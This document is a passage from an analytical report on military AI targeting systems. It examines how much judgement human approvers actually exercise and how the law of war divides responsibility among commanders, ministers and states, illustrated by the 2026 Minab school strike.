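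AI can save time only on the steps that people perform. It can't make a missile fly more slowly or bring it within sight of a radar any earlier, so the strongest confirmation arrives no sooner. An opponent can also cancel out the time saved. Carter showed that missile designers could answer a boost-phase defence by making the engines burn faster, and a country that feared a quicker American response could move its submarines closer or fire its missiles on lower, shorter paths. Commanders may use up any time that remains, because if a system can produce an assessment in 20 seconds, they will be tempted to plan on having an answer in 30.

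A government gains much more time by having weapons it does not need to fire quickly. Missile submarines at sea can survive an attack on the homeland and retaliate hours or days later, so a president who relies on them can wait to see whether any warheads land. Silo-based missiles create the pressure to launch on warning, the option that Odom wanted to cancel.

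## How much judgement does the approving human exercise?

Governments tend to answer fears about automated warfare by pointing to the person who approves each strike. On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the war with Iran, Admiral Cooper said in a video that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when to fire. By then, American forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), and Cooper said that AI could cut work that used to take hours or even days to seconds. On 16 April he told a Pentagon briefing that people were "always in the loop", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026).

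Cooper's statement is about who decides last. It would be true of a general who spent an hour with a lawyer over one building, and equally true of a captain who approved 300 buildings in a shift without rejecting any. To tell these cases apart, one has to ask what would have happened if the software had proposed the wrong building. The approval involves real judgement only if the person had a fair chance of noticing the mistake and stopping the strike. That chance depends on five conditions:

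1. The person has time to examine the case.
2. Some of the information comes from outside the system that proposed the target.
3. The person is competent to judge both the target and the software's likely errors.
4. The person has the power to refuse, or to ask for more evidence.
5. Refusing brings no penalty.

In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that users need time to deliberate, a second source to check against, an understanding of the system's limits and the practical ability to disregard it. Freedom from penalty belongs on this list too, because an officer who would lose a promotion by refusing has little real power to refuse.

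### The conditions in wartime

Public evidence on how long officers spend reviewing each target is poor. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (Task & Purpose, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said under oath that American forces had used AI to hit 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages about one target every three minutes, but it does not measure review time, because many officers may have worked in parallel and staff may have prepared some of the targets long before the war.

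*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) draws on a Washington Post investigation to argue that early reports that officers had only 20 seconds to review Lavender's output were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a reviewer could have had plenty of time and still approved the wrong names, because a superior had already decided how much doubt to tolerate.

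Independent information can be hard to obtain. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that generations of officers learned, sometimes painfully, to double-check what they were told. Software should make this easier, but they fear users will assume that the system "already cross-checks everything". Chatbots can make the problem worse. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare and Its Implications for Behavioral Ethics*, a military AI adviser told Manson that a chatbot could produce several false reasons for a strike the questioner already wanted, depending on how the question was worded.

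Software can also find facts that a human team would have missed. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes Palantir engineers demonstrating a tool that searches documents analysts rarely have time to read, looking for signs of civilians near a target. A supplier's demonstration shows what the tool is for, but it isn't evidence of how well the tool works in a war.

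Competence includes knowing when the software is likely to fail. For example, an image classifier that learned to recognise tanks in European winters may do badly in a desert. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that engineers generally can't yet build systems that detect such failures or warn the operator of them. The officer therefore has to know when to expect them. The ICRC worries that as systems grow more complex, a user may be willing to question an output but unable to do so.

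Penalties for refusing a target need not be formal. *The 'Need' for Speed* (Bo and Dorsey, 2024) quotes an Israeli source who told +972 that "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". American officers have heard mixed messages. Three months after Hegseth's remark about "stupid" rules of engagement, Cooper sent his commanders a memo reminding them of their duty to protect civilians, and wrote that a force that fights with discipline and obeys the law "is more lethal, not less" (Breaking Defense, *In memo to CENTCOM commanders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians*, 2026). His spokesman called the memo a general reminder. Neither man's statement shows that anyone has been penalised for rejecting a target, but a major who hesitates over one has to guess which man's view will influence their next appraisal.

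### Trusting too much, trusting too little and wanting to act

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, such as a label that misidentifies a bus as a missile launcher. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. People are more prone to both when they are tired, hurried or overloaded, since accepting the output saves effort.

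Better software doesn't necessarily help. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these mistakes with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Someone who has seen a system get 200 cases right has little reason to study the next one closely. A command that improves its software could therefore have fewer errors overall but catch a smaller share of those that remain. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and treats over-reliance by people, more than autonomy in machines, as the main danger of military AI.

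Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: a person rejects sound advice because it comes from a machine. Kahn and colleagues count the Vincennes as an example, because the crew, under extreme stress, overrode correct information from Aegis. Training officers to distrust software would therefore be a poor way to correct automation bias. An approver who rejects a tenth of all targets at random looks independent, but will stop the same proportion of good strikes as bad ones, and may overrule a correct warning that a building is a clinic.

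Bo and Dorsey also point to action bias, the tendency to do something even when doing nothing would turn out better. In the standard example, football goalkeepers nearly always dive for a penalty, although they would probably save more shots by staying in the middle more often. Bo and Dorsey argue that action bias is part of the reason a large supply of targets makes more strikes likely. One of the officers they quote from +972's reporting said that after calling off an attack you moved straight on to the next, because "the targets never end".

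The mechanism is plausible, but a larger number of targets would lead to more strikes even without action bias. A reviewer who rejects 20 per cent of targets will approve 40 out of 50 and 80 out of 100. To find action bias, a researcher would have to show that the share of rejections falls as the queue grows, and Bo and Dorsey offer no such figures. Kahn and colleagues also note evidence pointing the other way. Psychologists have found that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which might make an officer cautious in peacetime. Inaction may attract more blame in a unit that counts strikes, or in one that has just lost soldiers to a fighter somebody let go.

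### Cadets and the general public

Kahn and colleagues ran their experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. The director of a compulsory course offered 529 cadets a tiny amount of course credit to take part, and 236 did. The comparison group came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2022 experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Japan, Russia and China. In that study, automation bias varied with people's knowledge of AI in a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little overrate what they know. For the West Point comparison, the researchers kept only the 702 participants who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

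Every participant looked at pictures of aircraft and used the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 10 or 7 seconds per round. In most of these rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

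| | Cadets | Comparison group |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer after advice from an adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

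The model estimates are about double the raw shares because they include only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of all rounds. On both measures, the cadets followed bad advice less than half as often, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. The result is encouraging for armed forces, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population.

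The practice scores make the comparison harder to interpret. With only two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than tossing a coin, and people who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who can see the right answer. The cadets' advantage remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were American and mostly men, the academy had selected them before it trained them, and they took the test after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to millions of people. Kahn and colleagues suspect that military education made the difference but accept that they can't prove it.

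Kahn and colleagues also conclude that both groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion, because participants rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of cases. That figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but their totals, 1,592 and 516, almost exactly match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The 45 per cent therefore probably includes many people who kept a first answer that was already correct. They also caution that keeping an answer may show confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

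Perhaps the most useful result for commanders is that the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested. They cared little whether it was a human or an AI. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust. However, chance determined whether the advice was correct, so the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other, and the cadets were relying only on the description. In a headquarters, that description would come from a supplier or a testing office, so a careful officer who believed an inflated test report could still approve bad targets.

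Kahn and colleagues report similar findings from surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow. Military respondents were fairly trusting of AI in principle but conservative about how forces should use and supervise it. Such surveys measure what people think they would accept, which may differ from what they do at the end of a 12-hour shift.

### Control lost before the final approval

In the aircraft task, a person looked at the evidence and formed a view before receiving advice. A commander using a decision support system usually sees the recommendation first, after software has sorted the evidence. An essay published by E-International Relations (2022) explains that this order matters because everything that goes into a decision process affects the result. A commander can therefore lose control of a decision well before approving it.

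Suppose software detects 400 vehicles in a valley. It discards 250 that score below a threshold, ranks the other 150, and shows the commander the ten highest-ranked vehicles that an aircraft can reach within the hour. She studies these ten carefully and rejects four, but she has exercised no judgement over the other 390. If the most dangerous launcher in the valley ranked 11th or scored just below the threshold, she can't choose it because she doesn't know it exists.

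*The Autonomous Conductor?*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, describes a likely outcome in which a person stays nominally in charge but works within limits increasingly set by machines. It quotes researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who say that a short list of options makes it hard to choose anything else. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reach a similar conclusion from reports of Israel's use of AI in Gaza. They object to treating these systems as tools that merely help people, because identifying and nominating targets are legally important steps.

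In the example, the software supports the commander and also controls most of what she can consider. This makes the popular distinction between AI that supports the "kill chain", the process of finding and striking targets, and AI that controls it less useful. Deptula told Task & Purpose that this distinction is the critical question. The commander's superiors may have wanted the software to limit her options. Kahn and colleagues observe that staff could be under standing orders to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, and the resulting mistakes would then come from a decision high in the organisation, not from a bias in the person at the screen.

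### Human staffs as filters

Arguably, none of this is new. Commanders have never read all the raw intelligence, and their staffs have always chosen what to show them. American planners write "decision points" into an operation where they expect the commander will have to choose, and they list the possible responses in a spreadsheet called a decision support matrix. If an enemy brigade crosses a river, for example, the commander may be choosing from options that a major wrote days earlier.

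People also filter information badly at times. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left a lot of information "on the floor", unreviewed, because it had too few analysts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that large staffs and careful procedures did not prevent NATO from bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or American forces from attacking a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. A program that reads everything and applies the same test to all of it could well be an improvement.

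The comparison with a traditional staff holds for selection but is weaker for the chances to object along the way. In a traditional staff, one person identifies the vehicle, another checks the no-strike list, another estimates the harm to civilians and a lawyer reads the file. Any of them can notice something odd and say so. The ICRC warns that a complex system can merge such steps into one output, which leaves the user to decide only whether to rely on it.

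Suppose 100 bad targets pass through four people in turn, and each independently catches 30 per cent of those that reach them. About 24 get through. If the same targets go to one person who catches 30 per cent, 70 get through. To do as well as the staff, software with one human checker would have to start with only about a third as many bad targets. The software might manage this, since people in one headquarters often share assumptions and would catch fewer errors than four independent checkers. A command ought to find out whether it does before replacing the staff.

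A commander can also press a staff officer for reasons, as a president can press a general. If the commander asks why a lorry is on the target list, an analyst may admit that the report came from one informant with a grudge. A chatbot can give a reason too, but that reason may have little to do with why the lorry was listed. Software may keep better records than a staff does, but a commander can use them only if there is time to read them before the strike.

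### Approvals that nobody has studied

Experiments on aircraft pictures can't show how generals and ministers behave when they approve real strikes. Both Horowitz and Kahn (2022) and the West Point study tested people working alone on a question with a correct answer. A minister usually has advisers in the room and may have hours to decide. The question in a real approval is whether the likely deaths are worth what the strike might achieve.

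It is unclear whether ministers would do better or worse than cadets. A defence minister can refuse an admiral without fearing for a military career, which makes the fourth and fifth conditions easier to meet. But the minister probably can't tell when a vehicle has been misidentified, and has to rely on officers for the summary. A general knows more about targets than the minister but has less time for each one than the analyst. Kahn and colleagues call for further experiments with sergeants, more experienced officers and teams. They also say that their design could not test errors of omission, which in a war would include targets and warnings that never reached the screen.

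Real approvals are difficult to grade, even for someone with access to them. The experimenters knew which aircraft were hostile, whereas investigators may never establish who was in a house that a bomb destroyed. A command could still use its records to measure how long each case stayed open, whether the approver looked at anything beyond the recommendation, and whether refusals became rarer as the number of targets rose. The refusal rate alone would be little evidence of judgement. If officers approve 99 per cent of targets, the staff may have removed the bad ones beforehand, or the officers may have stopped checking. Cooper's statement in March included no figures that would help to tell which.

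## How does the law divide responsibility between commanders, ministers and states?

Admiral Cooper promised that people would always make the final decision. That promise changes little in law, because people and states already bear every duty under the law of war, whatever software they use. Working out which people bear which duties is harder. A colonel who approves a strike, a minister who sets its limits and the state they both serve can each be responsible in a different way, or not at all.

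Suppose two states at war have both joined the main treaties. One of them uses a targeting system that refers any strike likely to kill more than five civilians to a general. To get quicker results, the defence minister raises the limit to 20, and a contractor's engineers change the setting that evening. The next day the system flags a man as an enemy rocket officer, because his phone number once belonged to one, and estimates that an attack on his house would kill six civilians. Under the old limit the case would have gone to the general, but now it goes onto a list of 40 targets that a colonel approves in an hour. The man is a schoolteacher, and the strike kills him, his wife, his mother and his four children.

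### Duties before an attack

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty reproduced in the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States and Israel never joined it, but both accept its most basic rules as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, and must treat a person as a civilian if in doubt. The treaty does not specify how much doubt is required, but Britain declared when it joined that the doubt must be substantial and must remain after a commander has assessed the available information.

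Proportionality forbids an attack if the likely civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Someone has to make this comparison for each strike. Six civilian deaths might be lawful if the target is a brigade commander about to fire on a city, but plainly excessive if the target is his driver. The minister's limit of 20 therefore determines who may approve a strike, but it can't make a strike lawful.

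The third duty is to take feasible precautions. Those who "plan or decide upon" an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be wrong. A minister who approves a strike on a particular house has decided upon an attack, so these duties apply. Raising a limit for thousands of future strikes arguably does not count as deciding upon an attack, although it may affect far more people.

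Lawyers judge all three duties by what a reasonable commander would have done at the time, not by the result. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) traces the idea to the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who laid waste to northern Norway in 1944 because he wrongly believed Soviet troops were close behind him. A court at Nuremberg cleared him of the charge of unlawful destruction because he had acted on the information he had. In the later case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the siege of Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that an attack was disproportionate if a "reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of the information, could have expected excessive civilian deaths.

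The colonel had an average of 90 seconds per target and no source besides the system. The ICRC thinks relying on a single system's output is unlikely to satisfy the duty to assess all available information. Trabucco and Larsen add that a commander who has reason to doubt a system must stop using it, even if superiors have ordered its use. But the colonel may have had no such reason. If a testing office had told him the system was highly reliable, his trust might look reasonable even if the test report was wrong. Trabucco and Larsen therefore recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to judge for themselves.

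The standard could also change as armed forces adopt these tools. Trabucco and Larsen expect better software to create a demand for greater certainty, which would make commanders more cautious or lead them to rely too heavily on the system. The standard could also weaken. If every colonel in an army approves 40 targets an hour, a court may find it hard to call one of them unreasonable for doing the same.

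### Article 36 and the legal review of software

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires a state, when it develops, buys or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A new missile clearly needs this review, but Trabucco and Larsen report no global consensus on whether a system that only recommends targets needs one too.

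The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska, whose argument they summarise, would decide by asking four questions:

1. Could the system make it harder for the state to obey the law of war?
2. Is it integral to military decisions?
3. Does it offer intelligence that a commander can act on, rather than simply display information?
4. Is it intended to contribute to harm on the battlefield, directly or indirectly, and capable of doing so?

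A digital map might meet none of these criteria, but the system that flagged the schoolteacher would meet all four. Trabucco and Larsen reply that armed forces already test such systems extensively before buying them, and that governments could add a legal check designed for software that is not a weapon. They concede that a system may receive less scrutiny under the law of war if it has no formal review.

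That is a significant concession, because a procurement test shows whether a system meets its contract, while a legal review determines whether forces may lawfully use it.

Even a formal review might have missed the problem in the invented case. The engineers changed the limit after the army had adopted the system, so the state would have needed a new review only if it treated the new setting as a new method of warfare. Outsiders also can't easily check whether states apply Article 36 to software. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) notes that no state has publicly disclosed a review of an AI-driven cyber tool.

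### Direct criminal liability

An unlawful attack is not always a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or "is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". Carelessness does not normally meet that standard.

Two war crimes could apply to the colonel. The first is intentionally directing an attack against civilians. The colonel believed the schoolteacher was a rocket officer. A mistake of fact is a defence if it means the accused lacked the required intent or knowledge, and the statute does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A court might therefore find that the colonel broke the law on precautions but still have to acquit him.

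The second crime is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage. The colonel expected to kill six civilians and a rocket officer, so a prosecutor would have to prove he knew that six civilian deaths were clearly too many for the purpose of killing that officer. The Protocol's proportionality rule does not include the word "clearly", so some disproportionate attacks are unlawful but are not crimes under the statute.

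Known error rates complicate the defence of mistake. Suppose the colonel knew that about 10 per cent of the people the system flagged were not fighters. Any one target was then unlikely to be a mistake, but if errors were independent, a list of 40 had a more than 98 per cent chance of containing at least one. He could be almost certain that approving the list would kill a wrongly identified person, even though he did not know which one.

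His knowledge would look much more like intent if a court treated the whole list as one attack, but a 10 per cent risk would probably not be enough if it considered each house separately. The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that recklessness could be enough for attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule is narrower. No court appears to have decided this question for a list produced by software.

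It would be harder still to convict the minister or the engineers directly. The statute covers a person who orders or induces a crime, but the minister changed a general limit and did not order an attack on a civilian family. The case against him would be stronger if he had known that officers would use the new limit to kill 20 civilians when targeting a driver or a cook. Someone who assists a crime, including by supplying the means, is generally liable only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Engineers who believed they were carrying out a lawful instruction had no such purpose.

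If the colonel had known the strike was criminal, the minister's limit would not have given him a defence. An order from a government or a superior, civilian or military, excuses a war crime only if the person had a legal duty to obey it and did not know it was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. The minister's limit permitted the strike but did not require it. The minister could not use ministerial office as a defence either, since the statute applies equally to heads of state, ministers and members of parliament.

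### Superior responsibility under Article 28

Under the doctrine of superior responsibility, superiors can be held responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets one test for military commanders and people effectively acting as commanders, and a more lenient one for other superiors, including most civilian ones.

| | Military commander, or person effectively acting as one | Other superior |
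|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Forces under the person's effective command and control, or effective authority and control | Subordinates under the superior's effective authority and control |
| Knowledge of crimes under way or about to happen | "either knew or, owing to the circumstances at the time, should have known" | "either knew, or consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them |
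| Connection with the superior's work | No separate requirement | The crimes concerned activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control |
| Failure to act | Did not take every necessary and reasonable step in their power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them for investigation and prosecution | The same |

Under both tests, the crimes must also have resulted from the superior's failure to exercise proper control.

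The tests differ most for a superior who never asks for information. If officers had repeatedly complained about the system, a general who did not read their reports might be liable because he should have known. A civilian minister in the same position would be liable only if clear information had reached him and he had deliberately ignored it.

Other courts and treaties use different wording. The ICRC's *Command responsibility and failure to act* groups several versions as forms of constructive knowledge, meaning knowledge that the law attributes to someone who ought to have had it. Malik and colleagues see an important difference between these versions and cite the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal refused to read "had reason to know" as "should have known" in his case. They required information that was available to him and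 that warned of crimes. In the judges' words, "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice".

On that reading, an error rate in a technical manual would not make a commander liable. The Rome Statute's "should have known" standard is broader, but it refers to crimes, not software errors.

In the invented case, if the colonel made an honest mistake, he committed no war crime, so there was no crime for the general or the minister to prevent. Neither superior would be liable under Article 28, even if they had been extremely careless about the system.

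Suppose the colonel recognised the schoolteacher's name and approved the strike anyway to meet a quota. He would have committed a crime, and what his superiors knew would become important. An audit showing that a fifth of the houses contained no fighters would probably not convict the minister, because it would be evidence of mistakes. A memo from a military lawyer warning the minister that officers were knowingly approving strikes on civilian homes would be much more serious. Records like those Maven keeps could also make it harder for a general to argue that he could not have found out what his officers were doing.

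### When a minister acts as a commander

A minister can count as a military commander without a uniform or rank, but being in charge of the armed forces is not enough on its own. If it were, the more lenient test would hardly apply to any defence minister. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* explains that commanders' duties bind both official and de facto commanders. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician who led his own armed movement, as a person effectively acting as a military commander. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018, mainly because they disagreed with the finding that he had failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

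Approving individual targets is good evidence that a minister is acting as a commander. If officers bring him a list every night, wait for his decision and treat it as an order, he is doing a commander's work whatever his title. The formal chain of command can matter too. US statute places the defence secretary in it, so he would find it hard to argue for the more lenient test if the Rome Statute applied. A British defence secretary who stayed out of operations would have a better case.

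It is less clear whether setting a threshold has the same effect. Setting limits on officers' use of force is an ordinary part of political authority, and if that were enough to make someone a military commander, every minister who approved rules of engagement would be one. However, a threshold can also work like a standing order. In the invented case, the minister's decision removed the general's review from a whole class of strikes, and the software applied the change within hours. A court would probably want more evidence of control over the forces, such as regular instructions about how to use the system, before applying the stricter test.

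This gives ministers an awkward incentive not to examine targets closely. A minister who questions officers in detail about their targets, as Cohen recommends, risks being judged by the stricter test. One who sets a number and never looks at the target lists has a better claim to the lenient test, even though he has less control over how the armed forces use that number. Asking questions shouldn't by itself make a minister a commander, but a cautious legal adviser might still tell him to avoid the lists.

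### States and crimes beyond the Rome Statute

The Rome Statute had 125 parties in March 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *Rome Statute*, and Hungary had given notice to leave. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Iran are not parties, but the International Criminal Court can still try their nationals for war crimes committed on a party's territory. Palestine joined in 2015, for example, so the Court claims jurisdiction over Israeli strikes in Gaza, which Israel disputes.

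Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, so the Court has no jurisdiction over American strikes on Iranian soil unless Iran accepts its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council refers the situation. The United States, Russia and China can each veto a referral.

Outside the statute, the law may not distinguish between commanders and ministers. Under the ICRC's statement of customary law, the test for commanders and other superiors alike is whether they knew or had reason to know of their subordinates' crimes. A national court that followed this test would not need to decide whether a minister had become a commander, but it would still need to find that a subordinate had committed a crime.

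Decisions to start a war fall under a separate crime, aggression. Only people who can control or direct a state's political or military action can commit it, so political leaders are obvious defendants. But unless the Security Council refers the case, the International Criminal Court cannot try aggression committed by nationals of a state that has not joined the court, or on that state's territory. A minister from such a state who relied on a faulty AI forecast to begin an invasion would normally face no charge at the court.

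The list of war crimes also depends on the kind of conflict. In wars between states, the statute makes it a crime to knowingly cause clearly excessive civilian harm. It has no equivalent crime for civil wars and other conflicts with armed groups, although intentionally attacking civilians is still a crime in those conflicts. If the minister had raised his limit for a campaign against insurgents at home, knowingly causing clearly excessive civilian deaths would not have been a separate crime under the statute.

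The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so it cannot prosecute the contractor as a company. It also defers to genuine national proceedings and may reject a case that isn't grave enough. It could reject a case about a single strike on one family for that reason, even if the evidence were strong.

### State responsibility

In the invented case, the legal claim against the state is much stronger than the claim against any individual. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state organ, such as an army, counts as the conduct of the state. Malik and colleagues argue that this rule settles attribution for autonomous systems that the armed forces use themselves. For attribution, it does not matter whether a colonel, an engineer's setting or the software had the most influence on the choice of target.

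A different rule covers private groups acting under a state's instructions or control. The International Court of Justice applied a demanding test to such groups in 1986, when it considered American support for rebels in Nicaragua. It held that financing, equipping and organising the rebels, and even helping to select their targets, was not enough to make the United States responsible for all their acts. This rule should not be used for a state's own army, because the state is responsible for its army's acts without proof of that kind of control.

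The other state must still show a breach, but it doesn't need to prove that anyone intended to kill civilians. Approving a strike on a house in 90 seconds without a second source looks like a failure to take feasible precautions, for which the attacking state would owe reparation. If its officers had checked everything they reasonably could, many lawyers would say that an honest mistake was no breach, so the state would owe nothing.

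The schoolteacher's surviving relatives could not bring a claim before the International Court of Justice. Their government would have to bring one, and the Court could hear it only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction. A successful claim could lead to compensation without identifying anyone who should have acted differently. Malik and colleagues observe that a state can also settle international responsibility internally without telling its legislature.

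### The dispute over a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, because the people who build and use them can't fully predict or control what the machines do. Drinkall describes a related concern that when people work with AI systems, the work is divided in ways that obscure who is responsible.

Malik and colleagues identify two legal problems. The system that carries out an attack cannot form criminal intent, and the commander who authorised it earlier can say he did not know what the system would do. They think command responsibility makes these problems worse, because a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs.

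Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make a commander liable for failing to control soldiers, but only if forces or subordinates commit crimes. Treating an AI system as a subordinate would not make the commander liable for failing to control it, so the gap would remain. A machine cannot commit a crime under the statute, and a court cannot punish it.

Those who think existing law is sufficient accept that a machine is not a subordinate, but do not think this leaves a gap in responsibility. An artillery shell is not a subordinate either, and the person who fires it is responsible for its use. The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgements about an attack and that responsibility for them cannot pass to a computer program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have affirmed that accountability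 cannot be transferred to machines, and that a human chain of command is necessary. Trabucco and Larsen argue that an Israeli commander could not escape culpability by blaming Gospel, because people at several levels authorise its targets.

This argument is persuasive about who has the duty, but less so about whether a court could convict that person. In the invented case, the colonel clearly had to verify the target, but he could be acquitted of a war crime because his mistake was honest. The ICRC itself accepts that these systems may make individual criminal responsibility harder to enforce.

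Much of this gap existed before AI. States chose not to make every careless killing in war an international crime, partly because soldiers have to act quickly on poor information. AI may widen the gap by spreading one decision among more people, each with some reason to rely on the others. The minister could assume that officers would check each house, the engineers could rely on the minister's authority, and the colonel could trust the test report. More strikes would also produce more such cases, even if software made each strike less likely to be a mistake.

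The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes adding "war torts", which would make states responsible for certain harm without anyone having to prove an individual's criminal intent. This could help the schoolteacher's relatives if it gave them a practical way to claim compensation, but it would do less to change the behaviour of a minister who doesn't pay it himself.

Some countries' military codes also punish officers for negligence. Under such a code, the colonel could face a court martial for approving the list too quickly, even if he had committed no war crime. Civilian ministers are generally not subject to these codes, so the minister who raised the limit would not face the same charge.

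## Who answers in practice when a strike goes wrong?

An officer can face a court martial only after somebody has worked out what happened and is willing to say so, which can take months. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In late September the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility, and by early December the Pentagon had not released its investigation.

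### The strike on Minab

Until 2015 the school grounds belonged to a neighbouring Iranian naval base, according to The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026). By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The school had its own website, and online maps labelled it as a school. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Planners get their target information from that database, which still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful armed force.

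In late February 2026 the Trump administration wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Planners loaded the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and it appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to need hours to assemble such a list and check it against an operation's aims, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes.

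The Pentagon also has specialists in civilian harm, who map a target's surroundings, assess how many civilians are there and suggest less risky ways to attack. Their review was optional but had become routine. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut many of these teams by about 90 per cent, leaving Central Command with one specialist instead of ten. Officials had decided to keep the specialists out of planning, and none of the specialists looked at the Minab site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake, although the school had its own website and was not hard to find.

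The first day's 1,000 strikes average out to about 86 seconds per targeting decision, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, but this average does not show how long anyone spent on Minab. Time pressure probably did more damage before the war began, because the demand for an overwhelming first day shortened the time for finalising targets. More time would have helped only if somebody had used it to look at a recent picture of the site.

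Counts of the dead differ. In March Iranian officials gave figures between 168 and 180, which had not been independently confirmed, according to an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The local prosecutor later counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. That is close to the toll in the American reporting.

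The timing is also uncertain. Some early reports described two strikes about 40 minutes apart, which would have left time to call off the second. But munitions researcher N.R. Jenzen-Jones thought the images and videos suggested that the school and the base were hit at or nearly at the same time (quoted in Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*).

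### What officials have said about AI

Arab News reported in September that the United States had not disclosed whether it used AI in this strike. Admiral Cooper has confirmed only that his forces used AI tools in the campaign. Unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation listed over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, along with outdated intelligence, hurried planning and the cuts to the civilian-harm teams. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* and Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* give the same causes, but both draw on a Bloomberg investigation, and all three accounts probably come from the same interviews.

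According to the officials, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Their account resembles an error of omission, in which staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data was sound. An older database would have given no warning either, but staff would have had less reason to wait for one. There is no public finding that the software mistook a school for a base. People had left the wrong label in the database years earlier.

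Palantir told reporters that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to rely on such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

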